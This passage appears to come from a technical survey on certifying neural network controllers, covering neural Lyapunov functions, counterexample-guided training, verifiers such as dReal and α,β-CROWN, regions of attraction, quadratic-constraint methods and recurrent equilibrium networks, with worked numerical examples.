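V has to be zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, used an ordinary tanh network for V and penalised negative values during training, so their verifier had to check the sign of V as well as its decrease. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, avoid the first check by multiplying a quadratic function by a bounded factor:

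V(x) = xᵀPx · (1 + a tanh(ψ(x) − ψ(0))), P = cI + RᵀR

Here x is the deviation from the equilibrium, ψ is a network, R is a trainable matrix, and the constants a (between 0 and 1) and c (above 0) are fixed. The factor never falls below 1 − a, so V is at least c(1 − a)|x|² for any ψ and R. Bounding the factor also makes V somewhat less flexible. With a = 0.5, the factor lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so along any ray from the equilibrium, the farthest point where ψ can put the boundary of a sublevel set is only √3 times as far out as the nearest.

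*Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) uses the Lyapunov function V = (φ(x) − φ(0))² + xᵀPx, which adds the network's term to the quadratic term instead of multiplying by it. The network's share of V has no fixed limit in this form.

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) point out in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* that a ReLU network φ is piecewise linear and the equilibrium usually lies inside one of the pieces. There φ(x) − φ(0) is linear, so it is negative on one side of the equilibrium. They add the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Rx, which makes V positive near the equilibrium if R is large enough. The verifier still has to check that V is positive farther out.

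### Turning the decrease condition into a loss

For a sampled loop x(k+1) = G(x(k)), the violation at a state x is

max(0, V(G(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x))

where κ is the fraction of V that the loop must remove at each step. The training loss is the average violation over a set of states. G contains the controller, so the gradient of the loss adjusts the controller and V together. In continuous time, dV/dt plus a margin takes the place of the difference.

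This loss does not reward a controller for doing better than required. For the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1u(k) with u = −Kx, V = x² and κ = 0.1, the violation is x² times the positive part of (1 − 0.1K)² − 0.9. Starting from K = 0, gradient descent raises K to about 0.51, where the loss reaches zero and training stops. With this gain, the deviation shrinks by only 5% per step, while K = 10 would remove it in one step.

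Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) write in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* that, in continuous time, a large margin forces the controller to use high gains and can make training diverge, while a very small margin gives slow convergence and can fall below the verifier's numerical precision.

Starting values also affect training. Chang and colleagues found that training from a random controller rarely worked, so they started from the linear-quadratic regulator for the linearised plant. Hu and colleagues first fit V to a bowl-shaped quadratic function.

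### Searching for counterexamples

Random samples can miss a thin region where V rises. Most methods therefore search for violations with projected gradient descent before running a verifier. The search starts from many states, moves each in the direction that increases the violation, and returns any state that leaves the allowed box to the box's boundary. Hu and colleagues take 60 steps and place 30% of their starting states near the edge of the region that the verifier excludes around the equilibrium, where verification often fails. Where tanh units saturate and the gradient vanishes, they use particle swarms, which need no gradient.

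Training alternates with a search for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions. Each violating state is added to the training set, and training resumes. Once the search finds no violations, a verifier checks the controller and the Lyapunov function together. If the verifier finds a counterexample, that state is also added to the training set and the cycle repeats.

Dai and colleagues compared this procedure, which adds counterexamples to the training set, with one that differentiates the largest violation found by their verifier directly with respect to the weights. On a pendulum with two state variables, the first method took 8.4 seconds on average and the second took 224. On a planar quadrotor with six, both took about 15 minutes. On a three-dimensional quadrotor with twelve, the first had not finished after five days, while the second took 66 hours. Dai and colleagues suspect that the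 growing training set covers a large state space too thinly, so the networks satisfy the conditions at the stored states but violate them elsewhere, though they call the comparison inconclusive.

### How a verifier covers every state

Satisfiability solvers such as dReal search for a state that satisfies a formula. The designer negates the Lyapunov conditions, giving for example "V is not positive or V does not decrease", and asks the solver for a solution in the box. If dReal reports that none exists, the conditions hold throughout the box. If it reports a solution, that state might not actually violate them, because dReal only guarantees that a slightly relaxed version of the formula has a solution. Chang and colleagues note that such false alarms do no harm, since they only add training samples.

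The solver works with interval arithmetic. Suppose the loop is G(x) = 0.5x and V = x². The decrease in one step is

D(x) = x² − (0.5x)²

For x between 0.1 and 0.2, the first term lies between 0.01 and 0.04 and the second between 0.0025 and 0.01. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as if they varied independently, so its lower bound on D is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. The true minimum is 0.0075, but a lower bound of 0 does not prove that D is positive. The solver then halves the interval and gets lower bounds of 0.0044 and 0.0125 on the two halves, which proves the decrease because both are positive.

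The other kind of verifier, α,β-CROWN, replaces each nonlinear operation by straight lines above and below it. On the same interval,

x² ≥ 0.3x − 0.0225, (0.5x)² ≤ 0.075x − 0.005

Subtracting gives D ≥ 0.225x − 0.0175, which is at least 0.005. The two lines share the variable x, so much of the error cancels and no split is needed. For a whole network, the program carries such lines backwards from the output to the input. Li and colleagues compare the amount of computation with that needed for an ordinary gradient.

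The lines that bound a ReLU unit's output fit poorly when its input interval is wide. For an input between −1 and 3, the upper line is 0.75(x + 1), which gives 0.75 at x = 0, where the unit's output is 0. Any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. If the program splits the interval at zero, the unit is exactly linear on each side.

When the bounds are inconclusive, α,β-CROWN splits the box and bounds each part separately, a procedure called branch and bound. It usually splits along the input with the largest product of slope and width, because that input contributes most to the uncertainty. The method is fast because a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The program also searches for counterexamples, and it stops when it finds a proof or a counterexample, or when time runs out.

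Dai and colleagues used a third method, mixed-integer programming. It represents a ReLU network exactly, with one binary variable for each unit that could be on or off, and finds the worst violation of the Lyapunov conditions. Every part of the formula, including the plant model, must be piecewise linear.

### From a box to a region of attraction

A verifier checks that the Lyapunov function V decreases throughout a box of states. The box need not be a region of attraction, because the state can leave it while V is still decreasing, and the check does not cover states outside the box. Dai and colleagues therefore use the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the verified box as the region of attraction.

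Verifying that V decreases over a whole box can waste most of the verified volume, because the stability guarantee covers only the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the box. If V = |x|² and the box is a cube centered at the origin, that set is the ball that touches the cube's faces. The ball fills 79% of the cube in two dimensions, 8% in six and 0.03% in twelve. The verifier also has to prove that V decreases in the corners, where it may not.

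Li and colleagues use a condition that avoids both problems. For every state x in the box, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or both

V(G(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and G(x) is in the box.

From any state in the box with V below ρ, the system then moves to another such state, so the set of these states is a region of attraction. This set can extend to the sides of the box, and V need not decrease at states where it is at least ρ. To find the largest ρ that passes the check, a program repeats the check with different values.

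Training can also enlarge the region directly. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos analyse a given loop and train only V. They evaluate V on a grid and count a point only if V decreases at every grid point where its value is the same or lower. The loss rewards a high count. Since a count has no useful gradient, they replace each yes-or-no test with a smooth function.

### The ball around the equilibrium

D is zero at the equilibrium, so no verifier can prove that D is positive on a box that contains it. Boxes near the equilibrium are also hard to verify. In the example above, interval arithmetic gives D a lower bound of −0.25h² on the interval from 0 to h, and each time the interval is halved, one piece still touches zero. Verifiers therefore exclude a small region around the equilibrium.

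The region Chang and colleagues exclude contains states whose squared entries sum to less than a constant, which is 0.04 for their pendulum. It is therefore a ball of radius 0.2, which includes leans of up to 11 degrees at zero velocity. They describe states inside such a ball as physically insignificant, but a lean of that size may matter to an engineer balancing a pole.

What happens inside matters because a certificate that excludes the ball proves only that the state reaches it. Consider again the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1u(k), now with u = −5x + e, where e is any error of size at most 0.05. Then

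x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.1e(k), so |x(k+1)| ≤ 0.5|x(k)| + 0.005

V = x² is guaranteed to decrease only if 0.5|x| + 0.005 < |x|, which means |x| > 0.01. A state within 0.01 of zero stays within that distance. No other choice of V can shrink this residual ball, because a constant error of 0.05 holds the state at 0.01.

A converter that rounds the command to steps of 0.1 introduces an error e of up to 0.05, as does a measurement perturbation of up to 0.01. The extra term in the earlier tanh network also stays within 0.05, so a verifier that excludes a ball of radius 0.01 would approve that network even though its equilibrium is unstable.

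Li and colleagues give a general condition for a disturbance w of limited size:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w), with ψ(w) ≤ ν

V then settles at or below ν/κ, provided this level lies within the verified set. In the example, V(next state) ≤ 0.5x² + 0.02e², because the right side exceeds the left by (0.5x − 0.1e)². So κ = 0.5, ν = 0.00005 and ν/κ = 0.0001, which again gives |x| ≤ 0.01. The disturbance may enter the loop anywhere, so a designer can cover measurement perturbations by giving the verifier one extra input for each sensor.

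If no error persists, a separate analysis can prove convergence inside the ball. Hu and colleagues linearise the loop at the equilibrium and find a quadratic function xᵀPx that decreases for the linear part. They then bound the curvature of the remainder, which gives a radius within which the quadratic function must still decrease, and use this to calculate how large the excluded ball may be. In one example the ball's radius was 0.1 and the limit was 0.83; in another, they were 0.04 and 0.062. The tanh network would fail at the first step because its linear part multiplies deviations by −1.5. However, Hu and colleagues estimate the curvature from densely sampled states, so this step is not a complete proof.

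Bechihi and Kapnopoulos instead choose the matrix P in V so that V itself decreases near the equilibrium, which makes a second function unnecessary.

### From exact states to estimated states

In Chang and colleagues' experiments, V was a neural network but the controller was almost always linear. They used dReal on four plants and reported regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of the LQ regulator. The total run time, presumably in seconds, rose from 26 for a pendulum to about 6,460 for a two-link robot. For the robot and a hovering fan, they relaxed the conditions slightly at the end to avoid numerical problems in dReal, which weakens those two certificates.

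Dai and colleagues used a neural network for the controller as well. They simulated their planar quadrotor from 10,000 starting states. The neural controller and the LQ regulator both reached the target from 8,078 of them, the neural controller alone from 1,918, and neither from 4. The LQ regulator often failed because it commanded more thrust than the motors could deliver.

*Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) also trains a Lyapunov function V and a controller together, for sampled plants. Hu and colleagues cite it for the gradient search for counterexamples.

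All these certificates require the controller to receive the exact state. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) removes this requirement. Its controller receives sensor outputs that may not reveal the whole state, and an observer estimates the rest. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) uses the same setting, with another network as the observer, and its verifier treats the estimation error as part of the state.

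A one-variable case shows why V has to include that error. Let the falling pole x(k+1) = 1.25x(k) + u(k) have the controller u = −0.75(x + q), where q is the estimation error and the observer halves q at each step:

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 0.75q(k), q(k+1) = 0.5q(k)

If x is zero and q is 0.1, the state moves to −0.075, so x² rises. The function V = x² + 2q² falls by 0.75x² + 0.75xq + 0.94q², which is positive unless both x and q are zero. Verification must then cover both x and q, which doubles the number of dimensions if the observer estimates every state variable.

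Such a certificate covers a wrong initial estimate that the observer gradually corrects, but not a continuing measurement perturbation, which keeps the error q from converging to zero.

*Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) covers random disturbances. If V decreases on average throughout the set where V is below c, a trajectory that starts at x(0) in this set stays there and converges to the equilibrium with probability at least 1 − V(x(0))/c. For example, if V(x(0)) is a tenth of c, the probability is at least 90%. The noise acts on the plant and must vanish at the equilibrium, so the guarantee doesn't cover ordinary sensor noise.

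The table lists the main results with a neural V and the perturbation that each certificate allows while the controller is running.

| Source | Plant (state variables) | Certified or verified region | Run time | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Pendulum (2) | Verified within distance 6 of upright | 26 s | None |
| Chang and colleagues | Two-link robot (4) | Verified within distance 0.5 | 1.8 h | None |
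| Dai and colleagues | Pendulum (2) | Verified for all angles, speeds up to 5 rad/s | Up to 3 h | None |
| Dai and colleagues | Planar quadrotor (6) | Verified for ±0.75 m, ±90°, ±4 m/s, ±2.75 rad/s | About 1 day | None |
| Dai and colleagues | 3D quadrotor (12) | Not given | 3 days | None |
| Junnarkar and colleagues | Pendulum (2, plus 2 in the controller) | Certified area of 12.5 rad·rad/s | 32 min | Torque disturbance |
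| Junnarkar and colleagues | Pendulum (2, plus 2 in the controller) | Certified area of 8.1 rad·rad/s | 115 min | Error in the applied torque |

None of these results includes a measurement perturbation.

### Certifying performance under disturbances

Junnarkar and colleagues replace the Lyapunov function with a storage function, and stability with a condition they call robust dissipativity. Let d be a disturbance, z the output to keep small, and q the effect of unmodelled dynamics. The next state is F(x, q, d). For every state with V(x) ≤ ρ, every disturbance up to a fixed size and every q that the uncertainty allows, two inequalities have to hold:

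V(F(x, q, d)) ≤ ρ

V(F(x, q, d)) − V(x) ≤ s(d, z)

The first inequality keeps the state in the certified set. Without it, when the supply rate s is positive, V could rise above ρ, where nothing has been verified. With s = γ²|d|² − |z|², the second inequality limits the L2 gain to γ. With s = 0, it guarantees only that V never rises, but the verifier proves a strict version outside a small excluded region, so V falls outside that region.

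The training loss has three terms. The first two penalise violations, one at random states and disturbances and the other at the worst points that projected gradient descent has found. The third is meant to enlarge the set, and penalises V at states that lie in a band around the initially certified set but outside the current set.

When the search has found no violation for several rounds, the program simulates the loop from states outside the current box. It keeps the trajectories that converge and enlarges the box to contain them. After training, α,β-CROWN checks both inequalities for different values of ρ to find the largest certified set.

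The test plant is a simulated pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kilograms on a half-metre rod. The motor's maximum torque is only 2% more than the torque gravity exerts when the pendulum is horizontal. The controller is a recurrent network with two state variables of its own and eight ReLU units. In one experiment, a disturbance of up to a tenth of the maximum torque acts on the pendulum, and the goal is an L2 gain of at most 100. In the other, the torque that reaches the pendulum may differ from the command by up to 25%, and the goal is stability. The table gives the certified areas in the plane of angle and velocity. The baseline uses matrix inequalities and replaces the sine and the torque limit with quadratic bounds.

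| Method | Area, gain bound | Minutes | Area, 25% torque error | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| α,β-CROWN, no training | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| α,β-CROWN, V trained | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| α,β-CROWN, V and controller trained | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

The largest certified area is 78 times that of the baseline, but most of this improvement came from the verifier. With the same controller and the same V, α,β-CROWN certified an area 51 times as large as the matrix inequalities did. Training both networks increased the area by another factor of 1.5. It could not have grown much further, because the gradient search found violations for areas above 13.1.

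The areas include every angle and velocity for which at least one choice of starting values for the controller's two state variables puts the combined state in the certified set. An engineer would have to start the controller with such values for the guarantee to apply.

The gain bound is also loose. With γ = 100 and a constant disturbance of 0.075 newton metres, it allows a long-run root-mean-square deviation of 7.5, in mixed units of radians and radians per second. Under the same disturbance, a controller whose torque rises with the angle at twice the rate needed to offset gravity would settle about 0.1 radians from upright. The guarantee that the state never leaves the certified set is more informative for this experiment.

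The proof also has a gap because the program verifies each candidate set on a box without proving that the box contains the whole set. To save time, it uses a tight box whose sides it finds by sampling, with a small margin added.

### Learning a certified controller from noisy data

Hu and colleagues start without a complete plant model. They assume that the dynamics are a combination of known functions with unknown coefficients:

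ẋ = A Z(x, u)

For a pendulum, Z contains the angle, the velocity, the sine of the angle and the motor torque. Z must include every function that appears in the plant's dynamics, but it may include others. An experiment records states, commands and state derivatives. If the derivatives are exact and the samples varied enough, least squares recovers A exactly.

With errors in the recorded derivatives, many matrices A are consistent with the data. Let X₁ contain the recorded derivatives, Z₀ the values of Z at the samples, Z₀† the right inverse of Z₀, and E the unknown errors. The true matrix is (X₁ − E)Z₀†, so

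dV/dt = ∇V X₁Z₀†Z − ∇V E Z₀†Z

The last term is unknown, but a matrix Δ bounds the errors, in the sense that ΔΔᵀ − EEᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. Since 2ab ≤ μa² + b²/μ for any positive μ, V decreases for every consistent plant if

2∇V X₁Z₀†Z + μ|Δᵀ∇V|² + |Z₀†Z|²/μ < 0

Training adjusts μ along with the networks, and dReal checks the inequality outside a small ball.

They tested the method on a simulated pendulum with 50 samples and errors of up to 0.01 in each derivative. The verified box covered angles up to 3.14 radians and speeds up to 2 radians per second. More samples did not make the task easier, though they still obtained certificates with up to 1,000. Their bound Δ grows with the square root of the number of samples, from 0.1 for 50 samples to 0.45 for 1,000, because it allows every error to take its worst value at once. If the errors were independent and random, averaging over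 more samples would make the model more accurate.

In this method, noise affects only the recorded data. The running controller receives the exact state, so the certificate covers uncertainty about the plant but not measurement perturbations.

### Where certificates go wrong

A certificate applies to the equations given to the verifier. Dai and colleagues first trained a network to imitate each plant's dynamics, then verified the loop with that network replacing the plant. For the 3D quadrotor, a more accurate network would have been too large for their verifier. In simulations with the original equations, V sometimes rose, although the quadrotor always reached its target. The network's mean squared error was about 0.0001, but an average does not limit the largest error, so it cannot be used to calculate a residual ball. For the loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) with V = x², if the error in the next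 state never exceeds m, V is certain to decrease when |x| > 2m.

The computation needed for verification rises steeply with the number of dimensions. A proof that needs eight intervals along each axis takes 64 boxes in two dimensions, about 262,000 in six and 69 billion in twelve. Branch and bound needs fewer boxes when it can leave large parts of the space unsplit. For mixed-integer programming, the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of units in the networks, though Dai and colleagues report that the solver skips most combinations in practice.

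Rounding and tolerances can also weaken a proof. In one example, Li and colleagues check that V(G(x)) − 0.9V(x) stays below 10⁻⁶ instead of below zero, to avoid problems at the equilibrium. If V = x², this guarantees a decrease only for |x| above about 0.003. A proof about exact formulas doesn't cover rounding in the controller's arithmetic. A designer can include that rounding as a bounded error e, which leaves a residual ball around the equilibrium.

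Finally, a certified region can be too small to be useful. Hu and colleagues certified a controller for the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos with three state variables, in a box that extends 1 unit in each direction from the equilibrium at the origin. Without control, the other two equilibria are at about (8.5, 8.5, 27) and (−8.5, −8.5, 27), so most of the chaotic motion takes place outside the box. The actual region of attraction may be much larger than the certified one. Dai and colleagues simulated their pendulum from many states outside the verified box, and all the trajectories converged.

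## Certifying a network through quadratic constraints

A designer can replace each activation function with a quadratic inequality that the function always satisfies, then search for a quadratic Lyapunov function that decreases along every trajectory the inequalities allow. The search is a semidefinite program and doesn't require splitting the state space into boxes.

### One neuron on the falling pole

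Let a single tanh neuron control the falling pole, so that x(k+1) = 1.25x(k) − q(k) with q = tanh(x). The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so q lies between 0 and x:

q(x − q) ≥ 0

This inequality is too weak here, because it also allows q = 0. The motor then does nothing and the pole falls, so no Lyapunov function can decrease. Near the equilibrium a tighter inequality holds. For |x| ≤ 2, the ratio tanh(x)/x is at least tanh(2)/2 = 0.482, so the graph of tanh lies between two lines through the origin, a region called a sector:

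(q − 0.482x)(x − q) ≥ 0

Let V = x². V decreases for every allowed q if some multiplier λ ≥ 0 satisfies

(1.25x − q)² − x² + λ(q − 0.482x)(x − q) < 0

for all x and q except x = q = 0. The last term is never negative for an allowed q, so the rest must be negative. The left side is a quadratic form in x and q, with the matrix

[0.5625 − 0.482λ, −1.25 + 0.741λ; −1.25 + 0.741λ, 1 − λ]

The matrix is negative definite if both diagonal entries are negative and the determinant is positive. With λ = 2, the diagonal entries are −0.40 and −1, the off-diagonal entry is 0.23 and the determinant is 0.35. Any λ from 1.41 to 10.6 also works. Every state that starts within 2 of zero therefore converges to zero.

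Widening the range lowers the sector's lower slope, and the test succeeds for every range up to |x| = 3.997. The loop has a second equilibrium at that point, where 0.25x = tanh(x), so the certified range covers the whole region of attraction.

A measurement perturbation v adds one more variable to the inequality. The neuron now receives x + v, and with V = 4x² every allowed q satisfies

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ 4.37v(k)² − x(k)²

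Summing over time shows that the root energy of the state is at most 2.1 times that of the reading errors, plus a constant. The sector bound holds only while the reading stays within 2 of zero, which is guaranteed if the state starts within 1.4 of zero and no error exceeds 0.6 in magnitude.

The method loses accuracy with more neurons. Suppose two neurons compute the same law as u = −2 tanh(x) + tanh(x). The inequalities treat their outputs as independent, so they allow the first neuron to respond as weakly as possible while the second responds as strongly as possible. V then decreases only if 1.25 − 2α + 1 < 1, where α is the sector's lower slope. This requires α > 0.625, so the certified region extends to at most 1.42 instead of 4.0.

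### Certifying a whole network

*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) extends the test to feedforward networks. The designer first assumes a bound on the inputs to the first layer, then propagates it through the later layers to compute a sector for each neuron. The semidefinite program searches for a matrix P and one multiplier per neuron. A second matrix inequality ensures that the assumed bound holds throughout the certified ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1. A larger bound allows a larger ellipsoid but loosens the sectors, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values.

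The basic theorem needs a linear plant, so certifying a pendulum required replacing its nonlinear parts with inequalities too. For angles up to 0.73 radians (42 degrees), the difference between θ and sin θ lies between 0 and 0.087θ. The limit on the motor's torque satisfies a similar sector bound. With these replacements, the program certified an ellipse of starting states for a controller with two layers of 32 tanh neurons. The ellipse cannot extend beyond 42 degrees because the bound on sin θ holds only up to that angle. On a strongly nonlinear plant, such inequalities either become loose or hold only in a small region.

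Sectors also do not limit how a neuron's output changes over time. They allow an output to lie on the upper line at one step and on the lower line at the next, even if the input has barely moved. An "off-by-one" constraint rules this out by applying the slope limits to changes between successive steps. Yin and colleagues tested it on a simulated car keeping its lane at 28 metres per second, again with 64 neurons and with up to 10% uncertainty in the steering response. The constraint raised the determinant of P⁻¹ from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, so the certified volume increased by a factor of about 1.9.

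The extra constraint adds one state per neuron to the analysis. For the car's four states and 64 neurons, P grows from a 4 × 4 matrix with 10 unknown entries to a 68 × 68 matrix with 2,346. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* that matrix inequalities of this kind require heavy computation for large networks and are prone to numerical problems, and that the estimated regions are generally conservative. For example, Junnarkar and colleagues certified regions for a pendulum that were up to 78 times as large as those from a matrix-inequality baseline.

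### Exact descriptions with polynomials

ReLU units show the weakness of sectors most clearly. Suppose two units control the falling pole, with q₁ = ReLU(x), q₂ = ReLU(−x) and u = −q₁ + q₂. Then u = −x, and the loop multiplier is 0.25. But any interval around zero contains inputs at which each unit is off, so the sector's lower slope is 0 on every such interval. The sector constraints therefore allow both outputs to be zero at once, which gives u = 0, and the test fails.

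Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*, build on earlier work that describes the unit exactly, with two inequalities and an equation:

q ≥ 0, q − x ≥ 0, q(q − x) = 0

Only q = ReLU(x) satisfies all three constraints. In the example, the constraints allow only q₁ − q₂ = x. Sets defined by polynomial equations and inequalities are called semialgebraic. To prove that V decreases on such a set, a computer program writes the decrease as a sum of squares plus terms that cannot be negative on the set. Finding the squares again requires solving a semidefinite program.

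No polynomial equation describes tanh, so Detailleur and colleagues propose a substitute:

cx / √(1 + (cx)²), with c = 1.171

It differs from tanh by about 0.001 at x = 1, and gives 0.920 instead of 0.964 at x = 2. They also replace softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. A network trained with these functions has an exact description, but an existing tanh network still needs an approximate one.

They also allow V to depend on the neurons' outputs as well as the state. With this wider choice, a V that is nonnegative and decreasing near the equilibrium does not guarantee stability. For example, the loop x(k+1) = 2x(k) is unstable, yet V = (x² − 4)²/5 is never negative and decreases from every nonzero state with |x| ≤ ½, because V has a peak at the equilibrium and falls as the state moves away. Earlier local methods avoided this problem by restricting V, usually to quadratic functions. Detailleur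 and colleagues instead require that the state never leave the region under study, which rules out the example. They then enlarge the region in alternating steps, none of which shrinks it.

The test network had two layers of five ReLU units and imitated a predictive controller for an unstable plant with two states. The certified region was smaller than the set of states from which the predictive controller could find a plan, but it included some states outside that set.

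This method needs a plant with polynomial dynamics, and the number of polynomial terms grows quickly with the number of variables. Two states, ten neurons, two more neurons that limit the command, and the command itself make 15 variables, or 30 for two successive steps. There are 5,456 products of at most three of these variables, so a full search with sixth-order polynomials would need a matrix with 5,456 rows and columns. Detailleur and colleagues used only some of the terms. Previous work with this kind of model handled networks of up to several hundred neurons. Some loss is hard to avoid, because deciding whether a loop is asymptotically stable is NP-hard in general, even if the network has a single neuron.

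### Networks that satisfy the inequality for any weights

Matrix inequalities can also guide design. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses them to synthesise controllers, at the cost of some conservatism. But a training program that must satisfy a matrix inequality at every step is practical only for fairly small networks. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, remove the constraint from training. Their controller has a state ξ, neuron inputs p and neuron outputs q:

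ξ(k+1) = Aξ + B₁q + B₂y + b₁

p = C₁ξ + D₁₁q + D₁₂y + b₂, q = σ(p)

u = C₂ξ + D₂₁q + D₂₂y + b₃

The neurons appear on both sides of the second line, so in general a program has to solve an equation for q at every time step. If D₁₁ has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, the program can compute the neurons one after another. This acyclic version includes ordinary feedforward networks, and on a vibration benchmark it was about as accurate as the general version.

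The guarantee is contraction: if two copies of the controller receive the same measurements, the distance between their states shrinks exponentially. A case with one state and one neuron shows how the construction achieves this. Let Δ denote the difference between the copies, and let Δξ⁺ be the difference at the next step. Inputs and biases cancel, which leaves

EΔξ⁺ = FΔξ + BΔq, ΛΔp = CΔξ

Training adjusts a 3 × 3 matrix X without any restriction. The program computes H = XᵀX plus a small multiple of the identity, which is positive definite for every X, and reads off

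P = H₃₃, E = (H₁₁ + H₃₃)/2, F = H₃₁, B = H₃₂, C = −H₂₁, Λ = H₂₂/2

Because H is positive definite, whenever Δξ and Δq are not both zero,

(2E − P)Δξ² − 2ΛΔq(Δp − Δq) > (FΔξ + BΔq)²/P = (E²/P)(Δξ⁺)²

The slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, so Δq(Δp − Δq) is never negative. Also, 2E − P is at most E²/P, since (E − P)² ≥ 0. It follows that (Δξ⁺)² < Δξ². For example, an X with rows (3, −2, 0), (0, 1, 4) and (5, 0, 1) gives

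ξ(k+1) = 0.196ξ + 0.157 tanh(2.4ξ + input)

whose slope with respect to ξ lies between 0.196 and 0.573. With n states and m neurons, X has (2n + m)² entries, or 360,000 for 50 states and 500 neurons.

Every contracting network of this kind has a finite incremental L2 gain, but it may be large. To impose a limit γ, Revay and colleagues add two terms to H, one built from the input weights and one from the output weights. Without a direct path from y to u (D₂₂ = 0), both terms are divided by γ. A smaller γ therefore makes H larger, which increases E and Λ and weakens the controller's internal connections. With a direct path, D₂₂ = γZ, and a Cayley transform keeps the norm of Z below 1, as in the Cayley layers. A similar construction gives incremental output strict passivity with a chosen margin.

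Revay and colleagues measured how the limit affects accuracy by training acyclic networks to predict vibrations in an F-16 aircraft. They estimated each network's gain by gradient search, which gives a lower bound on the true gain.

| Gain limit γ | Measured gain | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None | 91.0 | 16.2% |

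For small γ, the guaranteed gain is close to the measured gain, so the bound is fairly tight. An ordinary recurrent network of similar size was typically about ten times as sensitive.

### From a stable controller to a stable loop

Contraction is a property of the controller alone, so a contracting controller can still destabilise a stable plant or fail to stabilise an unstable one. For linear plants, Revay and colleagues solve this problem with the Youla–Kučera parametrisation, which adds the network to a conventional controller that already stabilises the plant.

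On the falling pole, the conventional part keeps an estimate x̂ of the state and corrects it by 0.75 times the surprise ỹ = x + v − x̂, the difference between the reading and the estimate. The command is u = −0.75x̂ + Q(ỹ), where Q is the network. With e = x − x̂, the loop becomes

e(k+1) = 0.5e(k) − 0.75v(k)

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.75e(k) + Q(ỹ)(k), ỹ = e + v

The network's output enters x and x̂ equally and cancels in e, so it never affects the network's input. Any contracting Q therefore leaves the loop stable. If Q has incremental gain γ and two runs have the same initial conditions but reading errors that differ by Δv, their states differ by at most (2.25 + 3γ)‖Δv‖ in root energy.

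This relies on an accurate model. If the pole's true growth factor is 1.25 + δ, the first equation gains a term δx(k), and the network's output feeds back to its input through the plant. The small-gain theorem still guarantees stability if δ and γ are small enough.

In an experiment on a linear plant, Revay and colleagues fixed a random contracting network with 50 states and 500 neurons and trained only its output weights. The command had to stay within ±5. The network responded with high gain to small disturbances and lower gain to large ones. A linear controller had to respond in proportion to both, so its gain had to be low throughout, and it did not bring the output back to zero.

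### A quadratic inequality for the plant

Wang and colleagues apply a quadratic inequality to the plant instead of the neurons. Their supply rate ax² + 2bxu + ru², introduced earlier, bounds the growth of the storage function V for every command u and yields the controller u = −(b/r)x. This controller stabilises every plant that satisfies the inequality with the same V and supply rate.

Checking the inequality seems to require samples of both x and u. For a plant ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, however, it is quadratic in u, so it holds for all commands if r > 0 and

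r(ax² − V′f) ≥ (bx − ½V′g)²

where V′ is the derivative of V. With several variables, this becomes a matrix inequality in x alone. Training on a plant with six states and three commands then needs samples in six dimensions instead of nine.

The controller is also optimal for a particular cost. For ẋ = x + u, choosing V = 3x² and the supply rate 6x² + 6xu + u² gives the controller u = −3x. This controller minimises the integral of 3x² + u², and the lowest cost from a starting state x is V(x). In general the cost depends on the trained networks, so Wang and colleagues add a training term that moves it towards the cost the designer wants.

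### Objections to recurrent equilibrium networks

Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, who build port-Hamiltonian controllers, object that recurrent equilibrium networks rely on quadratic storage functions, which may limit what these networks can represent. Port-Hamiltonian controllers allow other storage functions. This objection matters less for memoryless controllers, since recurrent equilibrium networks already include all feedforward networks.

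Later work has answered the objection for analyzing controllers but not for constructing them. Detailleur and colleagues show that their polynomial method covers recurrent equilibrium networks, so a designer can certify the loop with a non-quadratic Lyapunov function. Junnarkar and colleagues train a closely related controller, a recurrent implicit network, together with a neural storage function. Both approaches need a check after training, whereas Revay and colleagues guarantee their property for any weights.

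The second objection concerns distributed control, where each subsystem has its own controller that communicates only with its neighbours. The weight matrices then need zeros in fixed places. Revay and colleagues can impose this pattern on D₁₁, because Λ is diagonal and dividing by it preserves zeros. But A is E⁻¹F, and inverting E generally makes those zeros nonzero. A designer can avoid this by giving each subsystem a separate network that reads its neighbours' measurements, but those networks cannot share their internal states.

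Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate themselves cite a method, built on recurrent equilibrium networks, that connects subsystems with finite L2 gains and guarantees that the combined system is stable for any parameter values. This method addresses much of the second objection, though each subsystem still has a quadratic storage function. Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate also acknowledge that their own controllers must have as many commands as measurements, a restriction that recurrent equilibrium networks do not have.

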